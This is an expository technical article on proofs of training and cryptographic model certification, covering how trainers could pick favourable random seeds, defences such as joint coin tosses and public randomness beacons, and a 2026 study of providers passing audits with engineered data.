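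A trainer can select some seeds without training, because the order of the records can be computed directly from the seed. Suppose the trainer holds out a tenth of the records for validation and wants to keep six particular records out of training. About one seed in a million puts all six in the held-out part. The trainer can find such a seed by hashing and shuffling, then train once and prove an entirely correct run.

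### The objection of 2025

Tan and colleagues describe a dilemma for seeds derived from hidden data. If the trainer hashes the commitment, it can vary the commitment's random string to get a new seed. If it hashes the data itself, it must prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly, which takes a lot of computation. For Garg and colleagues' benchmark dataset of about 268 million numbers, the proof would have to cover about 34 million evaluations of a hash function that takes in eight numbers at a time.

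This extra work may be acceptable in some protocols, because the trainer hashes the dataset only once, however many passes the training makes. In Akgül and colleagues' private mode, for example, the proof already has to cover the hashing of each record whenever training uses it, so one more round would add little to a run with many passes. But the trainer would also have to keep the seed secret to prevent guessing, and the proof would then have to cover the generation of the weights and the order too.

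The other response is to keep hashing the commitment, which takes little computation, but prevent the trainer from choosing the random string. The trainer could commit to a secret key before it collects the data, calculate the random string from that key, and prove that it did. Or a data supplier could prepare the commitment, as Garg and colleagues' definition permits. The verifier should not choose the random string, because anyone who knows it can test guesses about the data.

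Both replies address the dilemma as Tan and colleagues state it, but neither stops a trainer who controls the dataset from altering a record to get a different seed. Hashing the data leaves a single possible seed only if someone else has fixed the exact records and their order, for example in a public benchmark, and the formula has no $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$. Otherwise, the trainer can still choose among seeds, even after doing the heavy computation the proof requires.

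### A seed from a ledger and the trainer's identity

A seed can also come from an event outside the trainer's control. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, do this for a blockchain in which participants earn rewards by training models instead of solving useless puzzles. They compute the seed as

$$\phi = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{previous block},\ \text{prover's identity}).$$

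Nobody knows $\phi$ until the previous block exists. Someone who already has a finished model when they submit its training task must therefore train again, because the old run used different batches.

The identity protects against theft, for example by the former employee in the earlier ownership dispute. The stolen model was trained on batches tied to the company's identity, so the employee would have to repeat the training with a new seed, which would normally produce a different model.

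Unlike the 2023 formula, this one does not involve the dataset, so the trainer must commit to its data before it can see the block. Otherwise, the trainer would know the order in advance and could choose the label 4.7 again. The task description, not the seed, specifies the initial weights, so whoever writes the task can still choose a convenient starting point. In the running example, a task that sets $w_0 = 1$ leads to 1.06 or 1.10, depending on the order.

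The trainer also keeps some choice of seed. In an open network, a trainer who can register a hundred identities gets a hundred seeds per block, and can wait for later blocks to get more.

The full mechanism gives the trainer more freedom. Verifiers re-run a random sample of the training stages, and to motivate them, Zhao and colleagues reward them for finding "flags". A flag is a stage that the trainer ran with one of two alternative seeds, also derived from $\phi$. The trainer privately decides which stages to flag and publishes a hash of that decision only after training. In the experiments, 200 of 1,000 stages were flagged. If the last 50 stages contain five flags of each kind, there are about 2.6 trillion ways to arrange them. A trainer could rearrange these flags and retrain the last 5 percent of the run until it liked the model, and every version would be valid.

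Zhao and colleagues would not count this as an attack, because their guarantee is economic. If $u(\rho)$ is the trainer's expected profit from running a share $\rho$ of the stages honestly, they require

$$u(\rho) < u(1) \quad \text{for every } \rho < 1.$$

A trainer who fakes one stage out of 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of escaping a check of 50 stages, even in the basic version without flags. But faking one stage saves only a thousandth of the computation and risks the whole reward, so cheating is unprofitable. This calculation assumes that the trainer cares only about the reward and the cost of computing. That assumption fails for a lender who profits from a particular model, and Zhao and colleagues leave such trainers largely to future work.

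## A seed from the verifier, a joint coin toss or a public beacon: protocols of 2024 to 2026

A trainer who can compute seeds without anyone else's input can try thousands and keep the one it prefers, even if the protocol fixes the formula. To prevent this, someone else must supply part of the randomness after the trainer has committed to everything it controls. The seed can come from the verifier, from a joint coin toss between the verifier and the trainer, or from a public beacon.

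### A seed from one verifier

In the simplest design, the trainer sends the verifier its data commitment $c_D$, the algorithm and the hyperparameters. The verifier then draws a random seed $s$ and sends it to the trainer, who trains with $s$ and proves the run. The statement includes $s$, so the verifier can check that the proof uses the seed it sent.

In the running example, the trainer commits to A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 2), and the verifier's seed puts A or B first with equal probability. The trainer gets a final weight of 0.52 or 0.56 and cannot influence which. The trainer must commit before learning the seed, because a trainer who already knew that A came first could commit to the label 2.9 for B and get 0.70.

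The protocol assures only the verifier who drew the seed. Another verifier can't tell whether the first one drew $s$ at random or let the trainer pick it. If every verifier insists on its own seed, the trainer must train a new model for each, which Tan and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. A group of verifiers could agree on one seed beforehand, but a customer who arrives after training would have to trust that at least one of them was honest.

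The verifier also learns the seed. With a short list of candidate datasets, it could replay the training on each one and find the dataset that was used, as described earlier.

### A joint toss that hides its result

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) needed a seed that neither side could choose and the verifier could not see. Their framework, *Confidential-DPproof*, proves that a trainer used differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one record. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

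$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The framework trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.55$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 1.73 times its original value, plus 0.00001. Training limits each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients in each batch.

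The noise protects the data only while it stays secret. Suppose the weight is 0.2 and the trainer takes a step on B, whose gradient is −3.2, with noise of 1.5:

$$0.2 - 0.1\,(-3.2 + 1.5) = 0.37.$$

Someone who knows the weights and the noise can recover the gradient −3.2. If they also know B's $x$ value, they can calculate B's label. A verifier who knew the seed could compute the noise, so the seed must stay hidden.

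The trainer should not choose the seed either. Noise makes the model less accurate, so the trainer has a reason to try many seeds and keep the one that gives the most accurate model. That choice depends on the data, so the privacy guarantee calculated for a single run no longer applies. Trying seeds would not shrink the noise itself much. For a model with 1,000 weights, the best of 1,000 seeds makes the noise vector in a single step only about 7 percent shorter than average.

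The protocol avoids both problems with a joint coin toss:

1. The trainer commits to its data. It then draws a random string $k$ and sends the auditor a commitment $c_k$.
2. The auditor draws a random string $r$, signs a hash of $c_k$ and $r$, and sends $r$ with the signature.
3. The trainer computes the seed $s = k \oplus r$, where $\oplus$ adds the strings bit by bit without carrying.
4. The trainer commits to $s$, trains with it, and proves that $s = k \oplus r$, that the signature is valid, and that all the randomness in the run came from $s$.

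If $k$ is 0110 and $r$ is 1011, the seed is 1101. A random $r$ makes every seed equally likely, whatever $k$ the trainer picked. The commitment must be binding, or the trainer could replace $k$ after seeing $r$. It must also be hiding, or the auditor could choose $r$ to fit $k$.

The signature covers $c_k$, so the trainer cannot combine $r$ with a string it committed to later. But the signature does not cover the data commitment. The auditor took part in the protocol and so knows that the data came first, but the signature alone does not prove this to anyone else.

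Outsiders have to trust the auditor anyway. For each committed bit $x$, the trainer holds a random string $M$, and the auditor holds a secret string $\Delta$ and the value $K = M \oplus x\Delta$. To change the bit, the trainer would have to guess $\Delta$. Outsiders can't tell whether the auditor gave $\Delta$ to the trainer, who could then change any bit. Abdolmaleki and colleagues rightly object that only the auditor can check these commitments. They also say that the commitments are not hiding, which seems mistaken, since $K$ is equally likely to be any string whether $x$ is 0 or 1.

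*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) uses a similar coin toss in private data collection, not training. Before the server sends its share of the randomness, each client proves that it can open its commitment, so a client with an invalid commitment fails before it learns the outcome.

### Waiting for a public value

A randomness beacon can take the verifier's place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that releases 512 random bits every minute, far more than a seed needs. A training protocol could use it as follows:

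1. The trainer publishes $c_D$, the algorithm, the hyperparameters $h$, a name for the run, and the future beacon round it will use.
2. A timestamping service records the publication.
3. The beacon releases the value $R$ for that round.
4. The trainer computes the seed from everything it published and $R$:

$$s = H(c_D \,\|\, C \,\|\, h \,\|\, \mathsf{name} \,\|\, R).$$

5. The trainer trains with this seed and publishes the model commitment and the proof.

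Here $C$ is the algorithm and $H$ a hash function. The trainer trains once, and any number of verifiers can check the proof later.

The beacon value $R$ resolves Tan and colleagues' objection to seeds computed from a commitment. The trainer can still change the commitment's random string, but it must fix the commitment before $R$ exists, so it can't tell which string will lead to a seed it likes.

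The trainer must name the beacon round in advance. If it could use any NIST value from a five-hour window, it would have 300 seeds to choose from.

With this formula the seed is public, so anyone can test guesses about the data. The trainer can hide the seed by adding a secret share, as in the joint toss. It publishes a commitment $c_k$ to the share $k$ with everything else and computes

$$s = k \oplus H(c_D \,\|\, c_k \,\|\, C \,\|\, h \,\|\, \mathsf{name} \,\|\, R).$$

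Verifiers calculate the hash themselves, so the proof only has to cover the opening of $c_k$ and the addition.

In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) combine a trainer's private randomness with public randomness, and propose the NIST beacon as the public source. Their work concerns training, but only of convex models with differential privacy. As in the optimum vicinity method, the trainer proves that a gradient is small, so initial weights and batches need no seed. The public randomness is for the noise, which requires 12,544 random values for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Anyone who trusts the beacon could check the resulting transcript, but Bell and colleagues note that the software they tested does not offer public verification.

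Randomness drawn after the commitment prevents the trainer from selecting a seed only if the training run depends on that randomness. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a scheme for very large models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The trainer first commits to its data, its initial weights and a specification that includes the seeds for shuffling and other random choices. The auditor later draws random numbers, but uses them only to choose which parts of the run to check. The trainer could therefore try several training seeds before committing to one. Deriving the training seed and the initial weights from the commitment and a later beacon value would prevent this.

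Tan and colleagues also object that a beacon makes training depend on an outside service and adds trust assumptions. The dependence seems minor, since a run needs only one value from the beacon and the trainer can experiment with its own seeds before registering. The trust assumptions, including trust in the timestamp, matter more.

### Evidence that the commitment came first

The proof does not show when the trainer made $c_D$. A trainer could wait for $R$, try a thousand random strings in the commitment, and publish the best result with a false date. The seed formula would still hold, and every training step would still be correct.

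A document that quotes $R$ must have been written after the beacon published $R$, because nobody could have known the value earlier. The beacon alone can't show that a document was written *before* $R$ was published, so someone other than the trainer must have recorded the document by then.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) work out how to do this for data sampling, not training, in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. Their protocol, NoCherry, lets the owner of a private dataset, such as a secret set of test questions for AI models, show that it revealed a random sample instead of hand-picked items. As in a training run, the owner first registers a commitment, and a later beacon value determines which items are sampled.

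The owner sends its commitment to several independent servers, and each records the time and signs a receipt. A verifier decides in advance which servers' receipts it requires. The owner can backdate a commitment only if all of the required servers collude.

The protocol uses drand, a beacon that a network of operators runs jointly. Drand releases a value every three seconds. The owner writes the current round number $a$ into the commitment, and all servers use the value from round $a + 2$. A server rejects a commitment that arrives too late for that round. If servers moved late commitments to the next round instead, they could assign the same commitment to different rounds, and the owner could pick the value it preferred. In tests where each server chose the round by arrival time, a one-second spread in arrivals caused servers to choose different rounds in 19 of 60 trials. With the round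 fixed in the commitment, the servers never disagreed in 807 accepted submissions.

A trainer can wait much longer. An hour between registration and the beacon value adds little time to a run that takes weeks, and it makes clock errors of a few seconds irrelevant.

### From the seed to the initial weights

If the seed is public, verifiers can compute the initial weights and batch positions themselves, so the proof only has to link the positions to the committed records. With a hidden seed, the proof must cover every step from the seed to the numbers that training uses.

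The first step is to expand the seed, for which Shamsabadi and colleagues use AES-128, a standard cipher. They encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, and each encryption produces 128 pseudorandom bits. A network with 10 million weights, at 32 bits per weight, needs 2.5 million encryptions.

The relation must assign each of these outputs to one purpose, such as a particular weight or the position of a particular record. If the trainer could skip an output, the assignments of all later outputs would shift, and the trainer would have a different run to choose from. The outputs must also have the specific distributions that machine learning relies on, and a seed for provable training must meet the requirements of cryptography too. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of attacks on the randomness in machine-learning software, points out that these requirements often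 differ.

Many networks start from Gaussian weights. The Box–Muller formula turns two uniform random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1 into a Gaussian one:

$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2).$$

Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a circuit for this formula to prove the noise in differentially private training. If $u_1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 0.125$, then $z$ is about 0.83. If the starting distribution has standard deviation 0.1, the initial weight is 0.083, or 0.08 rounded to two decimals.

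Finite-field arithmetic has no built-in logarithm, square root or cosine, so the proof needs tables or approximating polynomials for them. The statement must specify the tables or polynomials and the rounding, so that each pair of random numbers gives exactly one weight. If the proof allowed an error of one unit in the last place, the trainer would have three choices for every weight. With 10 million weights, that is $3^{10{,}000{,}000}$ starting points, and the trainer could steer the run without trying different seeds. The rule must also cover the case $u_1 = 0$, where the logarithm is undefined.

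A slightly inaccurate Gaussian for initial weights doesn't harm soundness if the statement being proved specifies it, but the guarantee for privacy noise depends on the noise's distribution. Bell and colleagues sample whole multiples of a small unit from a truncated Gaussian and increase $\delta$ to account for the inaccuracy. On a laptop, their protocol took 0.15 milliseconds per value for noise with standard deviation 1. At that rate, 10 million initial weights would take 25 minutes.

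### From the seed to the batches

To shuffle the dataset, the trainer can give the record at each position a random key from the expanded seed and sort the records by key. If record A gets key 71 and record B gets key 23, B comes first. The proof must show that the keys come from the seed, that the sorted keys are in increasing order, and that the sorted list contains the same key-record pairs as the original list.

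For the last of these, a random combination turns each pair into a single number. Call the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in the original list and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ in the sorted one. The verifier picks a random field element $X$, and the trainer proves that

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (X - a_i) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (X - b_i).$$

If the lists contain different numbers, the two sides agree for fewer than $n$ values of $X$, so they almost certainly differ at a random $X$. The permutations in Garg and colleagues' protocol also preserve the contents of the list, but the trainer chooses them. Keys derived from the seed remove that choice unless two keys are equal, so the statement needs a rule for ties.

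NoCherry shuffles by drawing positions one at a time, which raises a different problem: making each position equally likely. Suppose the program has a random number from 0 to 7 and needs one of three positions. Dividing by 3 and taking the remainder gives 0 and 1 three times each but 2 only twice. Karamuk and colleagues avoid such bias by discarding some numbers, here 6 and 7, and drawing again. In a proof of training, the trainer would have to show that every number it discarded was 6 or 7, because otherwise it could discard any draw it disliked.

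Some training programs sample *with replacement*, which means that every place in a batch gets an independently drawn record. The proof then has to show that each position comes from the seed and that the trainer used the record at that position in the committed dataset. With two draws in the running example, the four possible sequences are equally likely:

| Records drawn | Final weight |
|---|---|
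| A, A | 0.38 |
| A, B | 0.52 |
| B, A | 0.56 |
| B, B | 0.64 |

Under the earlier relation, the trainer could reach 0.38 or 0.64 only by leaving out a record. Here an honest run produces one of these values half the time, because it draws records with replacement. In a large dataset, $n$ such draws miss about 37 percent of the $n$ records. An auditor who wants every record to be used must therefore ask for a shuffle.

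The sampling method also affects privacy. Shamsabadi and colleagues shuffle the data and split it into batches, a common practice that they concede does not completely match how the privacy guarantee is calculated.

### Registering many runs

A beacon gives the trainer one random seed for each registered run, but it doesn't limit how many runs the trainer may register. A trainer can register 20 runs on the same data, each with a different random string in the commitment. When the beacon releases $R$, it has 20 seeds, and it needs to prove only the run it prefers. It gets an outcome of probability 1 percent with probability

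$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Karamuk and colleagues calculate how repeated secret registration affects data samples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the owner must reveal 100. With one registration, the sample has a 35 percent chance of missing all the bad items. With five secret registrations, the owner has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one sample that misses them all.

A public register of runs lets verifiers count attempts. Servers in NoCherry also accept only one commitment under each name, which consists of the owner's public key, a label and a sequence number. The verifier fixes the name before the draw and requires receipts from the chosen servers for the same commitment. If at least one of these servers enforces the one-commitment limit, only one commitment under that name can succeed. For a training run, the name could be the identifier of a planned release,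 as suggested earlier for configurations.

This rule doesn't prevent registrations under other names or keys. Anyone can create new keys freely, so a verifier who accepts any key gives the trainer unlimited attempts. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to whoever runs the system. They plan for it to be used by a group of institutions comparing video models, where each institution joins by invitation and has one identity. A dishonest server could also hide some registrations. A public log that nobody can edit would expose such omissions, but NoCherry doesn't include one.

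### Abandoning a run

A trainer with a single registered run can still try the seed and, if it dislikes the result, claim that a machine failed. If the verifier lets it register again, the trainer gets another seed, so it needs 100 registrations on average to obtain an outcome that has probability 1 percent. The joint toss has the same weakness, since the trainer knows the seed as soon as it receives $r$.

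In NoCherry, the verifier therefore doesn't rely on the owner to report its registrations. After the draw, it asks all the required servers what they hold under the agreed name. If it finds a commitment for which the owner can't provide a complete set of receipts and revealed items, the audit fails. An owner whose submission failed at one server by accident also fails the audit.

Training has an advantage here, because the verifier can insist on the original seed however often the hardware fails. In exact arithmetic, the data, settings and seed determine the model, so the trainer can repeat the run or resume from saved weights and get the same result.

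Sometimes, however, the weights grow out of control and the run produces nothing useful. An honest trainer would then want a new seed. The registration could define this failure in advance, for example as a loss above a stated limit, and allow a second seed $H(s \,\|\, 1)$ only with a proof that the failure occurred.

Under Bell and colleagues' definition, if a trainer's behaviour changes the distribution of results, the verifier must reject with probability at least proportional to the change. A trainer who wants an outcome of probability 1 percent and abandons all runs that don't produce it would abandon 99 percent of runs. If each abandoned run counts as a failed verification, the trainer gains nothing from selective abandonment.

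### Biased and corrupt beacons

Whoever influences $R$ can also help the trainer. In some beacons, several contributors commit to random strings and then reveal them, and the beacon combines the results. The last contributor to reveal sees the outcome first and can withhold its string if it dislikes the result. If the beacon then continues without that string, the contributor has chosen between two values. Five contributors who cooperate and reveal last can choose among 32 combinations:

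| Contributors who can withhold | Possible values | Chance of a 1 percent outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 32 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% |

Karamuk and colleagues exclude Ethereum's built-in beacon because participants who act near the end of each period can bias it.

A *verifiable delay function* can prevent this. It is a calculation that takes a long time even on many computers working in parallel, but whose result anyone can check quickly. If contributors have ten minutes to reveal their strings and the calculation takes an hour, the last contributor must decide whether to reveal its string before it can know the outcome. The calculation must take longer than the reveal period even on the fastest hardware an attacker might own.

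Drand avoids the problem in another way. Its operators jointly sign each round, which has only one valid signature. Any sufficiently large group of operators can produce that signature, so no single operator can change the value or block it by staying silent. But if enough operators collude, they can compute future values and tell the trainer, who can then use them to choose its commitment before registering. Verifiers would not detect this, because the timestamp would be genuine.

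Combining beacons reduces the dependence on any one operator. Bell and colleagues suggest XORing the NIST value with values from other sources, and say that the result is random as long as one source is. This requires the other sources to be independent of the random one. If an honest beacon publishes 0110 first, a corrupt operator who wants the result to be 0000 can also publish 0110. Hashing the two values together wouldn't solve this, since the operator could try millions of values before choosing one. Either the sources must commit to their values before any of them publishes, with a penalty or a delay function to deal with withholding, or all the values must pass through a delay function.

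*Certified randomness* aims to show that a value is fresh even if its supplier is dishonest. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses it to generate random values, and does not cover training. A hash of the latest blockchain block determines a set of random programs for a quantum computer. The supplier runs them and must publish the outputs on the blockchain before a deadline. A test then measures how often the outputs are ones the programs should favour. An ideal quantum computer scores about 1, and outputs made up without running or simulating the programs score about 0. Simulating the programs on ordinary computers would also give a high score, but should take too long to meet the deadline.

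A high score shows that the outputs contain some real randomness, assuming there is no faster way to fake them. The protocol then combines them with another source of randomness to obtain a uniformly random value. A client could still start several rounds and keep the one it prefers, so Yeoh and colleagues require the verifier to take the first valid round after a time the verifier has specified. Existing protocols of this type take a lot of computation to verify, but a training run would need only one such value.

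## Honest training on engineered data: the certification study of July 2026

A trainer that commits to its data, takes its seed from a beacon and proves every update still chooses the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, examines what a verifier can then conclude about the model's behaviour. It mainly studies definitions for *cryptographic model certification*, in which a provider commits to a model and proves to an auditor, in zero knowledge, that the model is accurate or fair. After the auditor certifies the commitment, the provider accompanies each prediction with a proof that the certified model produced it, so it can't switch to another model undetected.

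### The proved predicate and the intended property

A certificate of this kind proves a *predicate* $f$, a yes-or-no test on particular inputs: the model $h$, the training data $S_{\mathrm{train}}$ and a set of audit records $S_{\mathrm{audit}}$. Many predicates ignore one of the two datasets. For accuracy, the test compares the share of wrong answers on $n$ audit records with a public threshold $t$:

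$$f(h, S_{\mathrm{audit}}) = 1 \iff \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{(x,y) \in S_{\mathrm{audit}} : h(x) \neq y\} \le t.$$

For demographic parity, a measure of fairness, the test is whether the approval rates of two groups differ by at most $t$. A proof of training fits the same pattern, with the seed counted as part of the training data:

$$f(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}) = 1 \iff h = \mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}}).$$

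But an auditor wants to know how the model will treat people who are not in the audit set. The study expresses this as a second property $F$, which concerns fresh data from the population $\mathcal{D}$:

$$F(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}) = 1 \iff \Pr_{S_{\mathrm{test}} \leftarrow \mathcal{D}}\left[f(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}, S_{\mathrm{test}}) = 1\right] > p.$$

The study requires only that $p$ be non-negligible. An auditor would want it close to 1, because with $p = 0.1$ a model could fail almost nine in ten fresh tests and still have the property.

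The predicate does not imply the property. A table that lists the right answer for each of 1,000 audit records makes no errors on them and contains no information about anyone else. The study measures the gap with a game:

1. The auditor draws $S_{\mathrm{audit}}$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
2. The adversary sees $S_{\mathrm{audit}}$ and outputs a model $h$ and training data $S_{\mathrm{train}}$.
3. The adversary wins if $f(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}, S_{\mathrm{audit}}) = 1$, $F(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}) = 0$ and $L(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}) = 1$.

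The predicate $L$ represents what the provider wants from the model. For an insurer that profits from refusing claims, $L$ might require the model to refuse more than 90 percent of them. The game evaluates $f$ directly, as if the proof system were perfect, so the adversary can't win through a cryptographic flaw.

A provider that controls the training data and knows the audit set can train honestly and still pass the audit with a model that performs badly on other data. In the study's experiments, honest training on suitably chosen data produced a model with over 99 percent accuracy on the audit set and under 30 percent on fresh samples from the same population. An earlier version, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, reported the same result. In the fairness experiments, the approval gap between men and women was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on other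 data. Sometimes the provider needed to know only a small part of the audit set, and an attack on differential privacy certificates needed no audit set.

Every training step in these attacks is correct, so adding a proof of training to the audit doesn't stop them. A simple comparison of the training data with the audit data doesn't stop them either. The study proves that a provider can pass a standard test for equal means on every feature, and the study's forged datasets also regularly passed a test for equal variances. The study doesn't rule out that another test would work.

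The evidence is strongest for decision trees, for which the study proves its method works. The method also succeeded against XGBoost on three datasets. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On one employment dataset, the networks averaged 89 percent accuracy on the audit data and 70 percent on held-out data, a much smaller gap than in the headline result. The study reports no results for an honestly trained network, so some of that gap may be ordinary overfitting.

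### Nine published schemes

The study reviewed nine schemes and found six at least partly exposed to this attack. Three of the six are proofs of accuracy: one for decision trees, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for a pipeline of older machine-learning methods. Their descriptions don't make clear when the provider sees the audit set, but they mention public datasets, which a provider can study beforehand. If the auditor keeps the audit records secret until the provider has committed to the model, these proofs are safe from the attack.

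The other three leave the choice of data to the provider. Confidential-PROFITT certifies the fairness of decision trees on the provider's own training data and assumes that the provider commits to the true data. In P2NIA, the provider generates the audit records itself, and the scheme includes no proof that the model produced the stated answers, so a cheating provider could change them. The third is Confidential-DPproof, the framework of Shamsabadi and colleagues.

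The study judged three schemes resistant. FairProof issues a fairness certificate for each customer query and needs no audit set. OATH audits the queries that customers actually send. Its initial check is exposed if the provider supplies the data, so its resistance depends on the later checks. The third scheme, from *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), already used a safe order. The provider commits to its weights, the customer commits to a test set by publishing its hash, and the customer reveals the set only after both commitments are made. Both sides also deposit money, and a provider that can't or won't prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit.

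The study chose the schemes as illustrations, so six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. The researchers also caution that they have not shown the earlier cryptography to be technically incorrect. The proofs establish the predicates they were designed for, but the inference from $f$ to $F$ fails. One of the researchers, Nicolas Papernot, had helped design both Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.

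### A definition that covers fresh data

The repair begins with a definition of certification for a property $F$ of the population. A protocol consists of three algorithms, $\mathsf{Commit}$, $\mathsf{Prove}$ and $\mathsf{Audit}$. The provider runs $\mathsf{Prove}$ on its private model and, if needed, its training data, while the auditor runs $\mathsf{Audit}$:

$$(\mathsf{com}, b) \leftarrow \langle \mathsf{Prove}(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}), \mathsf{Audit} \rangle.$$

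The result is a commitment $\mathsf{com}$ and a bit $b$, which is 1 if the auditor accepts. Completeness requires that a model with property $F$ pass, except with small probability. Binding must hold for both the model and the training data.

Soundness needs some slack, because the closer a model's error rate is to the threshold, the more records the auditor needs to tell which side it is on. Distinguishing 5 percent from 5.001 percent with confidence would take billions of records. The study therefore introduces a slightly weaker property $\tilde F$ and defines *$\tilde F$-relaxed knowledge soundness* with knowledge error $\kappa$. Let $p_{\mathrm{acc}}$ be the probability that a dishonest provider passes. There must be an efficient extractor whose success probability satisfies

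$$p_{\mathrm{ext}} \ge p_{\mathrm{acc}} - \kappa.$$

The extractor succeeds if it outputs either an opening of $\mathsf{com}$ to a model and training data with $\tilde F(h, S_{\mathrm{train}}) = 1$, or two different openings of $\mathsf{com}$. If the commitment is binding, the second outcome has negligible probability. Ordinary knowledge soundness would guarantee only that the extracted model passes on the audit set in the statement. The relaxed version allows some error in the property but extends the guarantee to the population.

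The study meets this definition with a template it calls *commit-sample-prove*:

1. The provider sends $\mathsf{com} = \mathrm{Com}(h; \rho)$, where $\rho$ is a random string.
2. The auditor draws $n$ records independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that it can open $\mathsf{com}$ to a model with $f(h, S_{\mathrm{audit}}) = 1$.

The designer may use any suitable commitment and proof system, but has to show that $f$ is a good test. For every fixed model, the two error rates must satisfy

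$$\Pr[f(h, S_{\mathrm{audit}}) \neq 1 \mid F(h) = 1] \le p_{\mathrm{fnr}}, \qquad \Pr[f(h, S_{\mathrm{audit}}) = 1 \mid \tilde F(h) \neq 1] \le p_{\mathrm{fpr}}.$$

The study then proves that an honest provider fails with probability at most $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ and that the knowledge error is $\kappa + p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$, where $\kappa$ is now the knowledge error of the underlying proof system.

In the security proof, the extractor recovers a model $h$ from one successful audit. It then rewinds the provider to just after the commitment and draws new samples until the provider passes again, which gives a second model $h'$. If the two models differ, the extractor has two openings of one commitment. If they are equal, $h$ has passed on records drawn after $h$ was fixed, which a model without $\tilde F$ rarely does.

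Repeating the audit adds at most $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$ to the error, even though each repetition gives a bad model another chance to pass. If a provider passes 1 percent of audits, the extractor needs about 100 attempts to see it pass again. But it starts these attempts only after a first success, which happens 1 percent of the time, so it makes about one repeat attempt on average.

### What the auditor learns

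The study's definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator that knows only the security parameter to produce output indistinguishable from the auditor's view of an honest run, for every model with property $F$. This view consists of everything the auditor receives and the auditor's own random choices. The study's simulator commits to 0 in place of the model, draws an audit set as the auditor would, and calls the simulator of the underlying proof system.

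The simulated audit always succeeds, so the theorem requires $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ to be negligible. However, the study suggests that a weaker form of zero knowledge could tolerate a small value.

According to a footnote, the result extends to malicious auditors if the underlying proof system is secure against malicious verifiers. But the extension also requires that the auditor cannot choose the records. Otherwise, the auditor could probe the model as described earlier, for example by sending 10,000 copies of one person's application, all labelled "approve", and learning the model's decision from whether the provider passes.

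### How many records an audit needs

Let $\ell(h)$ be the model's true error rate in the population and $\hat\ell(h)$ its error rate on the audit set. With a margin $\delta$, the study uses these three conditions:

| Condition | Holds if |
|---|---|
| Intended property $F$ | $\ell(h) \le t$ |
| Test $f$ | $\hat\ell(h) \le t + \delta$ |
| Guaranteed property $\tilde F$ | $\ell(h) \le t + 2\delta$ |

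Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, limits both error rates of the test to $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. To keep them below a chosen value $q$, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/q)}{2\delta^2}.$$

Suppose an auditor wants an insurer's model to be wrong about at most 5 percent of claims, and chooses $\delta = 0.02$ and $q = 0.001$. The formula gives 9,502 records. If the auditor rounds up to 10,000, the model passes with at most 700 errors. A model with a true error rate of 5 percent or less then fails with probability at most 0.00067, and one with a rate above 9 percent passes with at most the same probability. The theorem gives no guarantee for error rates between 5 and 9 percent. Halving $\delta$ to 0.01 narrows this range to between 5 and 7 percent but requires four times as many records.

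An auditor who can't accept more than 5 percent error must set $t + 2\delta = 0.05$. With the same margin, $t$ is 1 percent, so only a provider whose model has at most 1 percent error can be confident of passing.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate but is very loose when errors are rare. A sharper calculation for the insurer shows that a model with a true error rate of 9 percent passes with probability at most about four in a trillion. The general bound gives much weaker assurance for zero knowledge. To bring $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ down to $2^{-128}$ with a margin of 0.02, the auditor would need about 112,000 records.

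Fairness audits need more data because the bound depends on the size of the smaller group. For demographic parity, the study bounds the error probability by $4e^{-2n_{\min}\delta^2}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of people from that group in the sample. With the same margin and error probability, the audit needs about 10,400 people from the smaller group. If that group is a tenth of the population, a random sample must contain about 104,000 people. The guarantee is also looser, since the true gap may exceed the threshold by $4\delta$.

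### Why the model commitment must come first

These calculations treat the model as fixed and the records as random. If the provider sees the records first, it can fit the model to them, and the bound for a single fixed model no longer applies. The sample would have to be representative for every model the provider might choose. For $N$ possible models, the individual bounds add up to $2N e^{-2n\delta^2}$. A model with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible versions, so the insurer's auditor would need about 28 million records by this method. If the provider commits to the model before seeing the records, the auditor needs 9,502.

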